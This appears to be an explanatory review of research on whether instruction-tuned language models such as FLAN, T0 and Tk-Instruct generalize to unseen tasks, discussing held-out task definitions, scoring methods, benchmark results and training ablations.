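# Do instruction-tuned language models generalize to new kinds of task?

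## What instruction tuning is, and what counts as an unseen task

Instruction tuning means further training a pretrained language model on many tasks, each described in natural language. A training task might be to translate a sentence or to say whether a film review is positive. Developers use the method to turn a model that only continues text into one that carries out requests. A tuned model also usually does better than the untuned one on held-out tasks, which researchers exclude from the tuning and use only for testing. Experiments with the models FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct showed this in 2021 and 2022.

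An instruction-tuned model that succeeds at an unseen task may be following the new instruction, reusing what it learned from a similar training task, or drawing on an ability it had before tuning. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the training consists of, how experimenters score answers, and how much the new task differs from the training tasks.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

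In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN on a 137-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia.

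A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. When Wei and colleagues asked their untuned model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it produced "The dog runs after the cat", which is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue.

Instruction tuning starts from datasets that researchers built for other purposes. Some of these are for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each example in an NLI dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. To turn the examples into prompts, researchers write a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for these fields. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced T0, gives the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A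 second template turns the label into a target answer of "yes", "maybe" or "no". If the premise is "The museum closes on Mondays" and the hypothesis is "The museum is open every day", the target is "no".

Most datasets get several templates. Wei and colleagues wrote ten for each of their 62 datasets, and up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They then mixed all the datasets, taking at most 30,000 examples from each, and resumed training.

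Call the instruction I, the input x and the correct answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Training maximizes, over all examples of all training tasks,

log p(y | I, x) = Σₖ log p(yₖ | I, x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

If the answer is the single token "no" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the example contributes log 0.2, or −1.61, to the sum. An update that raises the probability to 0.6 improves this to −0.51. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, so T0, for example, is not trained to produce the input.

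The objective does not directly reward attention to the instruction I. When the input x alone reveals the task, as with two sentences marked "premise" and "hypothesis", a model can score well on the objective while ignoring I. Much of the later dispute comes from this.

In testing, the parameters stay fixed. A zero-shot test supplies only the instruction and the input, with no worked examples in the prompt.

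### Two ways to score an answer

Many tasks have a small output space, the set of answers the task allows. For these tasks, Sanh and colleagues rank the allowed options o by log p(o | I, x), take the top option as the model's prediction, and report accuracy. On a yes/no task, the model therefore doesn't have to generate either word, only to give one a higher probability than the other.

Wei and colleagues point out that this procedure is flawed because probability spreads over different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose "no" gets 0.30, "yes" gets 0.25, and "correct" and "it does" share another 0.30. The affirmative answers total 0.55, but "no" still ranks above "yes". To address this, they append the word OPTIONS and the list of permitted answers to the prompt. The procedure also puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one.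 Sanh and colleagues chose not to correct for this.

The alternative is free generation, in which the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with a reference answer. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the source of Tk-Instruct, uses ROUGE-L for this comparison. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m words and the output has n words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, 2L/(m + n), often multiplied by 100.

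Suppose the reference is "What can measure the volume of a liquid" (8 words) and the output is "What measures the volume of a substance" (7 words). The longest sequence of words they share is "what the volume of a", which has 5 words, so the score is twice 5 divided by the 15 total words, or 67 out of 100. That seems fair. But "The treaty was not signed in 1990" scores 92 against the reference "The treaty was signed in 1990", although it states the opposite. And if the reference is "yes", the output "it follows" scores zero even when it means the same thing.

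Wang and colleagues consider free generation the more realistic test because it makes no task-specific assumptions. They also find that their ROUGE-L rankings agree well with accuracy on classification tasks. However, a gain under free generation can come partly from learning the expected answer format, which a model doesn't need to learn when it only ranks the answer options it is given.

### Five degrees of novelty

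"Unseen" can mean several things, and a model may manage the milder kinds while failing the stronger ones. In rising order:

1. A new example. A model tuned on film reviews from the IMDB dataset gets another IMDB review.
2. A new wording. A model that learned to spot duplicate questions on the website Quora from a plain template now gets a prompt in which a site administrator asks whether to merge two posts.
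3. A new dataset. After tuning on IMDB reviews, the model has to judge restaurant reviews from Yelp.
4. A new task. The model has to write a quiz question from a science fact in the QASC dataset, having practised question writing only on other datasets.
5. A new task type, that is, a whole group of datasets that ask for the same kind of output from the same kind of input. The model has to write questions after tuning that included no question writing of any sort.

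*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) tested both a new task and a new task type, using question writing. With only the QASC question-writing task held out, the tuned model scored 56 on ROUGE-L with instructions and 20 without. With all question writing held out, the scores were 17 and 6. Instructions helped in both cases, but scores were far lower when the whole type was held out. The two test sets differ, so the drop from 56 to 17 does not cleanly measure the effect of holding out the whole type. The easier condition also left other QASC tasks in training, which contain the same kind of science facts.

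The boundaries between task types are partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included no dataset from any group it belongs to. When they tested NLI, they also removed paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) from the tuning data, because they thought the two tasks too similar. Sanh and colleagues kept it in. They argue that a paraphrase needs entailment in both directions, while NLI tests only one, and when one of them went through two NLI datasets, almost none of the entailed pairs were paraphrases. They did hold out sentence completion, because they thought it might be too close to NLI. The same NLI test after the same training could therefore count as a new task type under one team's rule but not the other's.

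They concede that question answering is too broad to keep fully separate from the held-out tasks. Every question in the question-answering dataset ReCoRD, for example, amounts to working out what an expression refers to, which is the held-out task of coreference resolution. Wang and colleagues add a different kind of precaution by dropping any training task that shares a source dataset with a test task.

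### One item worked by hand

One item in RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels, has the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." as its premise and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." as its hypothesis. One of the templates that Sanh and colleagues use for two-label NLI data gives the premise, then asks "Based on the previous passage, is it true that" followed by the hypothesis, and ends with "Yes or no?" The right answer is "No". If the model's log-likelihoods are −0.4 for "No" and −1.3 for "Yes", its answer counts as correct because "No" ranks higher.

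When Wei and colleagues held out NLI from FLAN's tuning mixture, they left in reading comprehension, including BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. A BoolQ-style question might follow a paragraph about a bridge and ask whether cars can use it. A model can answer by finding the relevant part of the passage, then outputting "yes" if that part affirms the point and "no" if it denies it. Applied to the headline, this routine finds "No Weapons … Found" and correctly outputs "No". The model can produce this answer without any notion of entailment, which concerns whether the first sentence could be true while the second is false.

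A model using the cruder strategy of answering "yes" whenever the words match would get this item wrong, since all seven words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

The difference between reading comprehension and entailment would be clearer if the premise were "Inspectors Continue Their Search in Iraq". This premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis, so the correct answer is "no" with two labels and "maybe" with three. Training on BoolQ gives little guidance for such cases, because its passages normally settle the question. FLAN's training does include some partly similar examples, since its reading comprehension group contains SQuAD 2.0, where some questions can't be answered from the passage.

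### Three explanations and what each predicts

Template retrieval is the explanation that a model handles a new instruction by reusing the behaviour of the most similar training task, as in the BoolQ routine. It can also account for some odd failures. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN, when asked to answer a question in Danish, translated the question into Danish. That is what one would expect if the mention of a language had triggered a translation habit. (In other trials the same model did answer in the language requested.)

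Ability selection is the explanation that the instruction picks out an ability the model acquired in pretraining. For example, FLAN's untuned base model scored 11.2 on English-to-French translation without examples and 31.5 with five worked examples in the prompt, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Five sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, so it must have acquired the ability in pretraining, even though the prompt without examples did not elicit it.

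Flexible instruction following is the explanation that the model's output depends on what the instruction means, even when it asks for something unlike any familiar task. This is closest to the stated aim of Wei and colleagues, who hoped that a model trained on tasks described in instructions would learn to follow instructions in general. Sanh and colleagues take no position on why prompts help.

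| | Task far from all training tasks | Instruction altered | Instruction conflicts with a familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template retrieval | Score drops toward the untuned level, or the output takes the form of the nearest training task | Little change while the wording still resembles a training template, even if the meaning is different; a drop when an equivalent wording resembles none | The familiar task's answer |
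| Ability selection | Score depends on how well pretraining covered the ability, whatever the distance from the tuning tasks | Little change while a keyword, the answer options or the input itself still identifies the ability | Usually the familiar answer, unless pretraining text also contained the unusual version |
| Flexible instruction following | Good score if the instruction is clear and the model can perform each step | Same answer under a paraphrase, a different answer under a different meaning, guesswork if the instruction is empty and the input leaves the task open | The answer the instruction calls for |

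The Iraq headline becomes a conflict if we add the rule "Answer yes if the second sentence does not follow, and no if it does," which makes the correct answer "Yes". A model that retrieves the BoolQ routine still outputs "No", and a model that selects an ordinary ability to judge inference most likely does too. Conflicts therefore isolate flexible instruction following but do little to separate template retrieval from ability selection. The useful tasks for separating those two are common in pretraining text but very different from the tasks in the tuning mixture.

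Success on a conflicting instruction is also better evidence than failure, because a model that fails may have registered the reversed rule but slipped in applying it, as people do when told to say "red" on seeing green.

More than one of these explanations can apply to a single answer. When a tuned model translates a sentence into French on request, its knowledge of French presumably comes from pretraining, while its habit of responding to a request instead of continuing the text comes from tuning. FLAN's tuning took fewer than 2% as many update steps as its pretraining, which fits this division. The mixture may also vary between models and tasks, so evidence for one explanation on NLI may not apply to summarization.

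### Precursors

In 2020 it was doubtful whether language models could respond to instructions at all. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the kind of instructions that crowdworkers receive, along with much simpler ones. GPT-2 correctly gave the nth word of a sentence 2% of the time, while always writing "the" would have scored 6.4%. When told to write sentences for an NLI dataset, it produced a valid set in 0.4% of attempts, and about a tenth of the outputs they examined drew on the sample caption in the instructions instead of the assigned one. *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) showed that training on some tasks can help with others, though it used examples in place of instructions. They trained a small model, BART-base, on part of a pool of 160 tasks and then fine-tuned it on a handful of examples of each unseen task. The first stage improved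 scores by a relative 35% when the pool was split at random, and by 17% when the unseen tasks were NLI and the training tasks were other kinds of classification. Mishra and colleagues combined instructions with cross-task training in Natural Instructions, which pairs 61 tasks with the texts that dataset builders had written for crowdworkers. On 12 held-out tasks BART-base scored 32 on ROUGE-L with instructions and 13 without, and additional training tasks helped only the model that received instructions. They also report that it beat GPT-3, a model over a thousand times larger that they could not tune, by 32 to 24, but GPT-3 led by 44 to 35 when the examples of wrong answers were removed from the instructions. BART-base kept most of its gain without examples of either correct or wrong answers, scoring 30 when it was trained and tested with only a one-sentence command and a definition of each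 task.

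## The original held-out experiments: FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct all made gains on held-out tasks. How strongly these gains support generalization to new kinds of task depends on what remained in the training data and whether the untuned model was tested fairly.

### Models and task collections

Wei and colleagues at Google sorted their 62 datasets into 12 groups by task type, including translation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a text to consult). For each group they tested, they tuned a separate copy of the 137-billion-parameter base model on most of the other groups. FLAN is therefore several models with slightly different training, and each reported score comes from a copy that was not tuned on that type of task.

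T0 came out of BigScience, an open research project that began at the company Hugging Face. Sanh and colleagues used a much smaller base model than FLAN's, the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. T5 is pretrained to fill gaps in web text, which does not prepare it to continue a prompt, so they used a version trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-token prediction. They tuned it on 39 datasets, with about eight prompts for each. Volunteers wrote the prompts and could be as inventive as they liked, provided that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task would understand the result. Unlike FLAN, T0 is a single model with four task types held out at once.

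Wang and colleagues aimed for breadth, and with 88 contributors they assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. One dataset can supply several tasks. The science-question dataset QASC, for example, is used for one task of tagging keywords and another of finding the words that two sentences share. Some tasks are synthetic, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a written definition. These definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions and 25 for those in the prompt collection behind T0.

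Tk-Instruct is the 11-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 757 of the English tasks. Its standard prompt contains the task definition and two worked examples in both training and testing, so its main result is not zero-shot. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 54.3 on ROUGE-L with this prompt, but 45.0 when trained and tested on definitions alone.

### Where each team drew the line

All three teams held out whole task types. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains that training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another, so removing only the test dataset from training is not enough. But a task type can also closely resemble other types, and the teams handled this differently.

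Wei and colleagues also removed two related groups of datasets from training: paraphrase detection when they tested NLI, and reading-comprehension datasets that require common sense, such as CosmosQA, when they tested commonsense reasoning.

The four task types missing from T0's training are NLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another; coreference resolution; sentence completion; and word sense disambiguation, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Sanh and colleagues chose NLI, coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation because most people can do them without training. They added sentence completion because it is close to NLI. They also kept GPT-3's test datasets out of T0's training to make the comparison with GPT-3 fair.

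T0's list of datasets shows that three paraphrase collections stayed in training: MRPC, PAWS and the Quora question pairs. Sanh and colleagues defend this choice by citing a finding that training on the Quora pairs before RTE lowers the RTE score compared with training on RTE alone. This supports the choice less than it appears to, because the finding concerns a model that is then trained on RTE's own labelled examples, which may make paraphrase practice redundant or distracting. T0 was never trained on entailment labels, so it might have gained more from paraphrase practice.

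FLAN and T0 each removed training data that the other kept. FLAN's NLI model had no paraphrase data but did train on commonsense tasks in which it picks the right ending for a passage. T0 had paraphrase data but no sentence completion. It also had no BoolQ, so it could not have learned the yes/no reading-comprehension routine that would solve the Iraq headline. Both models still scored around 80% on RTE, which suggests that none of these three neighbouring tasks is indispensable. Template retrieval is still possible, because each model had some practice at checking one text against another, FLAN from BoolQ and T0 from paraphrases.

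T0's boundary around commonsense tasks is looser than FLAN's. Sanh and colleagues found that datasets described as testing common sense range from everyday physics to graduate-level theorems, so they grouped question-answering datasets by format instead. CosmosQA and Social IQa, in which the model picks the most plausible answer about an everyday situation, therefore count as multiple-choice question answering and remain in training. T0's held-out datasets include COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and Story Cloze, in which it picks the better ending to a short story. Both count as unseen under T0's rule, but FLAN's rule would have removed CosmosQA from training before testing on them.

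Wang and colleagues held out 12 of their 76 task types, which gave them 119 English test tasks and 35 in other languages. The held-out types include entailment, coreference, word analogies and identifying what a speaker is doing in a dialogue. Their rule against shared source datasets also kept the model from training on the test material under a different instruction. But 76 types divide the field more finely than 12 would, so holding out one type leaves more closely related tasks in training. For example, one held-out type is judging whether a question can be answered from a given text, while question answering itself stays in training.

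Some of the 119 tasks also share a source, so they are not all independent tests. All eight word-analogy tasks come from one source, and five of the coreference tasks come from another.

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 137 billion parameters | T5, 11 billion | T5, 11 billion |
| Types held out | One of 12 at a time | 4 of 12 together | 12 of 76 together |
| Further exclusions | Selected neighbouring types | GPT-3's test datasets | Tasks that share a source dataset with a test task |
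| Test prompt | Instruction | Instruction | Definition and two examples |
| Answers to classification tasks | Model sees a list of the options | Highest-ranked option | Free generation |

These rules apply only to the tuning data. A test item may still have appeared in the pretraining data, and two of the teams checked for this. Wei and colleagues found that nearly every item in the first two rounds of ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, shared text with the pretraining data, almost always in the premise only. Across their datasets, FLAN did not do consistently worse on the items without overlap. T0's pretraining data contained matches for about 5% of the RTE hypotheses, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and for 9% of HellaSwag items, where the model chooses how a passage continues.

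### Gains over the untuned models

FLAN's main result is that it outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received worked examples. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever FLAN template had scored best on a separate set of labelled examples. This is a mild departure from zero-shot testing, since someone with a truly new task has no labelled examples with which to choose a template. Wei and colleagues also report averages over all templates, which avoid this problem. On CommitmentBank (CB), an NLI dataset with only 56 validation items, FLAN scored 83.9 with the best template and 64.1 on average.

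GPT-3 differs from FLAN in its pretraining data as well as its tuning, so the comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative. Google Research reports that FLAN outperformed zero-shot prompting of that base model on 21 of the 25 tasks. The table below gives accuracy on seven of the datasets that both FLAN and T0 held out. FLAN's scores are averages over templates and T0's are medians.

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | FLAN's base | FLAN | T0's base | T0 |
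|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (NLI) | 50 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| CB (NLI) | 33 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 33 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 32.9 | 39.4 |
| COPA (cause or effect) | 50 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| Story Cloze (story ending) | 50 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuation) | 25 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

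The tuned models score within three points of each other on RTE, yet FLAN gained 5 points from tuning and T0 gained 29. On COPA, FLAN gained less than 1 point and T0 about 36. The gains differ because of the baselines. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same instructions as T0, and on most datasets it did little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar and found that their untuned model scored near zero on most tasks that require written output. They therefore gave it the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written, which resemble ordinary text for a model to continue.

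A gain measured T0's way therefore combines any improvement at the task itself with any improvement at responding to instructions. FLAN's comparison removes much of the second, but probably still favours FLAN a little, because nobody had adjusted GPT-3's prompts to suit the untuned model. The two base models also differ greatly in size, so prompts may not explain the whole gap between the baselines.

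Some of FLAN's gains are large even against the stronger baseline. Accuracy rose from 41.8 to 77.4 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 21.9 to 66.5 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In translation from English to French, FLAN scored 32.9 BLEU without examples, close to the 31.5 its untuned base model scored with five. The two were within about two points of each other in five of the six translation directions. This is a clue to where such gains come from, since ability selection predicts that an instruction after tuning will do roughly what worked examples did before.

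On NLI, however, tuning helped more than examples did. On the first round of ANLI, the untuned model scored 39.6 without examples and 39.0 with five, while FLAN scored 47.7. Tuning may have taught the model a skill that carries over to NLI, or it may simply have been more effective than five examples at eliciting what the model already knew.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of its 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. If anything, the comparison favored GPT-3, because Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all available prompts, while GPT-3's developers had published one score per dataset. When Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with their ten prompts, it scored 58.8 with the prompt that matched the published wording, below the published 63.5. With the other nine, it did little better than guessing. GPT-3's published score therefore probably reflects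 its best prompt.

They also tried T0 on 14 language tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark of tasks that many researchers contributed and expected to be difficult for language models. These tasks are less likely than another NLI dataset to resemble the training data. T0 scored higher than the untuned T5 on all 14, but the gains varied widely. Accuracy at working out the order of a set of objects from clues rose from 31 to 55%. On Vitamin C, which asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, it rose from 38 to 65%. On six tasks, the gain was under four points. For example, accuracy rose from 51.6 to 52.5% at telling true statements from common misconceptions, and from 50.0 to 51.8% at judging syllogisms. Versions of T0 trained on more datasets did better on many of the tasks. On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one version of T0 beat every ordinary language model that Google had supplied for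 comparison.

In the Super-NaturalInstructions test, Wang and colleagues included reference points that make the scores easier to interpret. These are the ROUGE-L results on the 119 English tasks:

| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the output of a worked example | 28.5 |
| Untuned T5 (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| Untuned GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 |
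| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow requests, partly by reinforcement learning from human preferences. Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by almost ten points with a sixteenth of the parameters. Its score was 72% of the way from that of the untuned T5 to that of a T5 trained on 1,000 labelled examples of each test task. On a sample of 60 tasks, crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. The scores for GPT-3 and InstructGPT are less precise than the others because the cost of running those two models limited their tests to 20 items per task.

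Copying an example's output scores 28.5, since a copied answer is right about half the time on a yes/no task with balanced labels. The untuned T5 barely improved on that, even with two examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did much better from the same prompts without any instruction tuning. A larger model could therefore achieve much of Tk-Instruct's gain over T5 from pretraining alone.

The gain was smaller on the 35 non-English tasks. A multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1, a little over a third of the way from the score for copying an example's output (50.3) to the score for training directly on the tasks (94.0).

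### Tasks that did not improve

Seven of FLAN's held-out commonsense and coreference datasets ask the model to complete a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues report a gain over the untuned model on only three of them. Scores fell by a point or less on HellaSwag and on two coreference datasets, Winogrande and WSC273. FLAN did much worse on ReCoRD, which asks for the expression that best completes a statement about a news passage. It scored 67.8, while the untuned model scored 87.6 with one worked example.

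The FLAN paper's explanation is that these tasks already have the same form as the pretraining task, which makes an instruction "largely redundant". This fits the datasets where the score hardly changed. But a redundant instruction should not lower the score, and on ReCoRD FLAN scored about 20 points below the untuned model.

T0 provides a more direct test. It scored below GPT-3 on only two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande, so Sanh and colleagues ran both again without instructions. On HellaSwag, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the model already had the ability and the instruction interfered with it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that T0 understood and followed the instruction. The result does not show whether the ability came from pretraining or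 from tuning, because Sanh and colleagues did not report how the untuned T5 does on the passages without instructions.

Removing the instruction made little difference on Winogrande, where median accuracy went from 60.5% to 62.2%. FLAN gained 13 points and T0 gained 46 on Story Cloze, a sentence-completion task that also asks for the better of two endings. The "redundant instruction" account therefore explains HellaSwag reasonably well but does not predict which completion tasks will improve.

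T0's weakness shows most clearly on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage with no options to choose from. T0 scored 18.7% and the untuned T5 6.2%, while a similarly sized version of GPT-3 scored 72.5%. A fill-in-the-blank prompt and a different edition of the dataset raised T0's score to 40.5%. Sanh and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their main results because it differs from the other completion tasks and because GPT-3 had probably seen more than half of the test passages in pretraining. Those are fair reasons, but the score of 9 out of 11 therefore omits a task on which T0 was far behind.

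Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, later tested T0 on less familiar material, comparing the 3-billion-parameter versions of T0 and T5 on algebra word problems from the AQuA dataset and price negotiations from CraigslistBargains. The untuned T5 was more accurate on both. However, it chose a few of the answer options most of the time, and Orlanski attributes to luck the fact that these were the common ones. T0 spread its answers more evenly and scored higher on F1, which here gives every answer option equal weight.

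So the result is not good evidence that tuning made the model worse at these tasks, but it doesn't show much skill either. With the prompts written for AQuA, the smaller T0 had a median accuracy of 17.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This version also scored close to guessing on ANLI and Winogrande, two of the original held-out datasets, so the result may not carry over to the full-size T0.

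The full-size T0 also did poorly on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, scoring 32.3, only two points above the untuned T5. Those tasks include RTE, CB, ANLI and Winogrande, all of which T0 had improved on in its own tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different in style from the ones T0 had trained on. Their test also required T0 to write out its answers instead of ranking the options, and it put worked examples in the prompt, which T0's training had not included. Whichever of these differences mattered most, T0's gains on held-out tasks depended heavily on receiving the tasks in a familiar form. A model that had learned to follow instructions in general should have handled a longer and more complete description of the same task better.

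FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence, a simple task much like one that GPT-2 had failed in 2020. The meaning of the instruction is obvious, and no training task type covers it, so the failure counts against flexible instruction following. But Wei and colleagues also show FLAN following some unusual instructions. Given a sentence about John reading a paper, it could put the sentence into the past tense or the passive. It could also replace the subject and the verb on request, producing a sentence in which Noam Chomsky was eating the paper, which is unlikely to be a memorized continuation. However, these are a few examples that the team selected, so we can't tell from them how often FLAN would get such requests right.

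### How the teams explained the gains

Wei and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that large models can learn to follow instructions. As evidence, they note that FLAN usually improved on tasks that people naturally state as instructions, but often did not on sentence completion. They also found that models tuned without written instructions did worse on held-out tasks. These findings suggest that instructions in training matter, but they do not show what the model does with the meaning of a new instruction, because an instruction could also help by marking which familiar task to perform.

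Wang and colleagues conclude that models "do learn to follow instructions" and can apply this to new tasks, because tuned models generally outscored untuned ones. That comparison alone does not establish the conclusion. A tuned model could also outscore an untuned one by retrieving templates from its training tasks, and with 757 of those, some may closely resemble the test tasks. The conclusion also fits poorly with T0, which had been instruction-tuned but gained almost nothing on their test.

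Sanh and colleagues do not choose among the explanations. They describe learning to understand prompts as task instructions as the leading hypothesis, but note that other researchers had already questioned whether a prompt's meaning matters much. They claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks at once, and that this training improves results on held-out tasks. This is the most defensible of the three positions, because all the headline scores come from prompts that describe the task correctly, and a model can do well on such prompts by any of the three routes.

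Sanh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 and similar models, which had no instruction tuning, can do some tasks zero-shot because they in effect trained on those tasks during pretraining. For example, many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which is the data one would use to train a model for closed-book question answering. If they are right, a model can have trained many times on a type of task that is missing from its instruction-tuning data.

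## Which changes in training raise held-out performance

An ablation changes one part of a model's training and repeats the tests to find out how much that part contributed. The FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct papers varied the number of tasks, the size of the model and the wording of the instructions. Later papers repeated some of these ablations with much larger collections of tasks, and with images. The experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than those of 2026.

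### More tasks or more examples

Wei and colleagues held out NLI, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, then tuned copies of their 137-billion-parameter model on one to seven other task types. They again left paraphrase detection and commonsense reading comprehension out of the tuning. Each added type raised the average held-out score except sentiment analysis, which added almost nothing. The score had not levelled off at seven types.

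Template retrieval can explain the exception, since judging whether a review is positive gives little practice at comparing two texts or recalling facts. But Wei and colleagues added the types in a single fixed order, starting with those that had the most datasets, so, as they point out, the curve can't show which type helped which test. Ordinary reading comprehension was among the seven, and it could account for much of any rise on NLI through the BoolQ routine. When they kept all seven types and used up to four datasets per type instead of one, the average rose by almost 10%.

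Wang and colleagues drew random subsets of their 757 English training tasks and tuned the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on each. Its ROUGE-L score grew by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of tasks. It rose from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757, or about 2.3 points per doubling. This growth is compatible with a model that gets better at following instructions in general, but also with template retrieval, because a larger random sample is more likely to include a task that closely resembles any given test task.

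The number of examples per task mattered much less. Tk-Instruct's score stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, and Wang and colleagues warn that more could lead to overfitting. Because 64 examples are few for teaching a skill from scratch, this result supports the view that the skills come mostly from pretraining, although 64 examples of each of 757 tasks add up to about 48,000.

Sanh and colleagues increased T0's training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score rose at both steps on all five NLI datasets, the only datasets in their main tests that were still held out. The first ten additions were datasets on which GPT-3's developers had tested their model. The last six came from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks, and included BoolQ as well as datasets for coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation. These additions were not a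 random sample. They gave T0 more training tasks and also tasks more similar to NLI, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Scores at three distances from training

The best evidence on the number of training tasks comes from *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories and used them to tune OPT, Meta's openly released counterpart to GPT-3. They then tested at three distances from the training data: new examples of training tasks, new tasks from categories that were partly in training, and categories that were entirely absent. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's zero-shot scores, averaged over the categories at each distance. Most of the scores are ROUGE-L and some are accuracy. The columns cover different tasks, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

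| Number of training tasks | Trained tasks | Partly held-out categories | Fully held-out categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44.0 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| 64 | 45.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| 256 | 44.4 | 26.9 | 46.1 |
| 1,024 | 44.9 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,531 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 54.5 |

Adding more training tasks greatly improved performance on new tasks, though the last 500 or so added little. It had no effect on performance on the tasks already in training.

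Part of this improvement comes from giving answers in the permitted format. On cause-and-effect questions, a fully held-out category consisting mostly of versions of COPA, the score rose from 17 with 16 training tasks to 62 with 1,531. Guessing on COPA would score about 50, so a model that scores 17 is mostly failing to give one of the permitted answers. The model trained on 16 tasks scored 50 when the prompt included five worked examples.

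The same holds for the fully held-out categories as a group. Five examples raised the 16-task model's average from 34.4 to 61.3, higher than the 1,531-task model scored without examples. The extra training tasks added 9 points when both models received examples, compared with 20 in the zero-shot test. A few examples can thus replace about half of what the extra tasks contributed, as ability selection predicts, but the other half remains unexplained.

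Scores on reasoning problems, a partly held-out category, stayed below 5 at every task count. When Iyer and colleagues devoted 1% of training to problems with written-out reasoning, the score rose from 2.4 to 31.3. Format can strongly affect this score because the reference answers contain the reasoning as well as the result, so a model that gives only a correct final answer scores close to zero on ROUGE-L. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model got better at reasoning.

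They also varied the number of training categories, starting with the largest. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, and the fully held-out average rose only from 52.4 with those four to 54.5 with all 93. Scores on individual categories changed much more. Grammar correction rose from 66 to 85, while word analogies fell from 33 to 14. Toxic-language detection, which was only partly held out, rose from 36 to 62, presumably because training came to include other tasks of that kind. Beyond several hundred tasks, the choice of categories seems to matter more than their number.

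### Model size

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for the 68 and 137 billion parameter models but lowered them for models of 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to also learn how to follow instructions.

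In contrast, Sanh and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter T0 improved on its untuned base. They offer two possible reasons. Unlike FLAN's base model, T5, on which T0 is built, was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which other researchers had found prepares a model better for fine-tuning. T0's prompts were also more varied and inventive than FLAN's.

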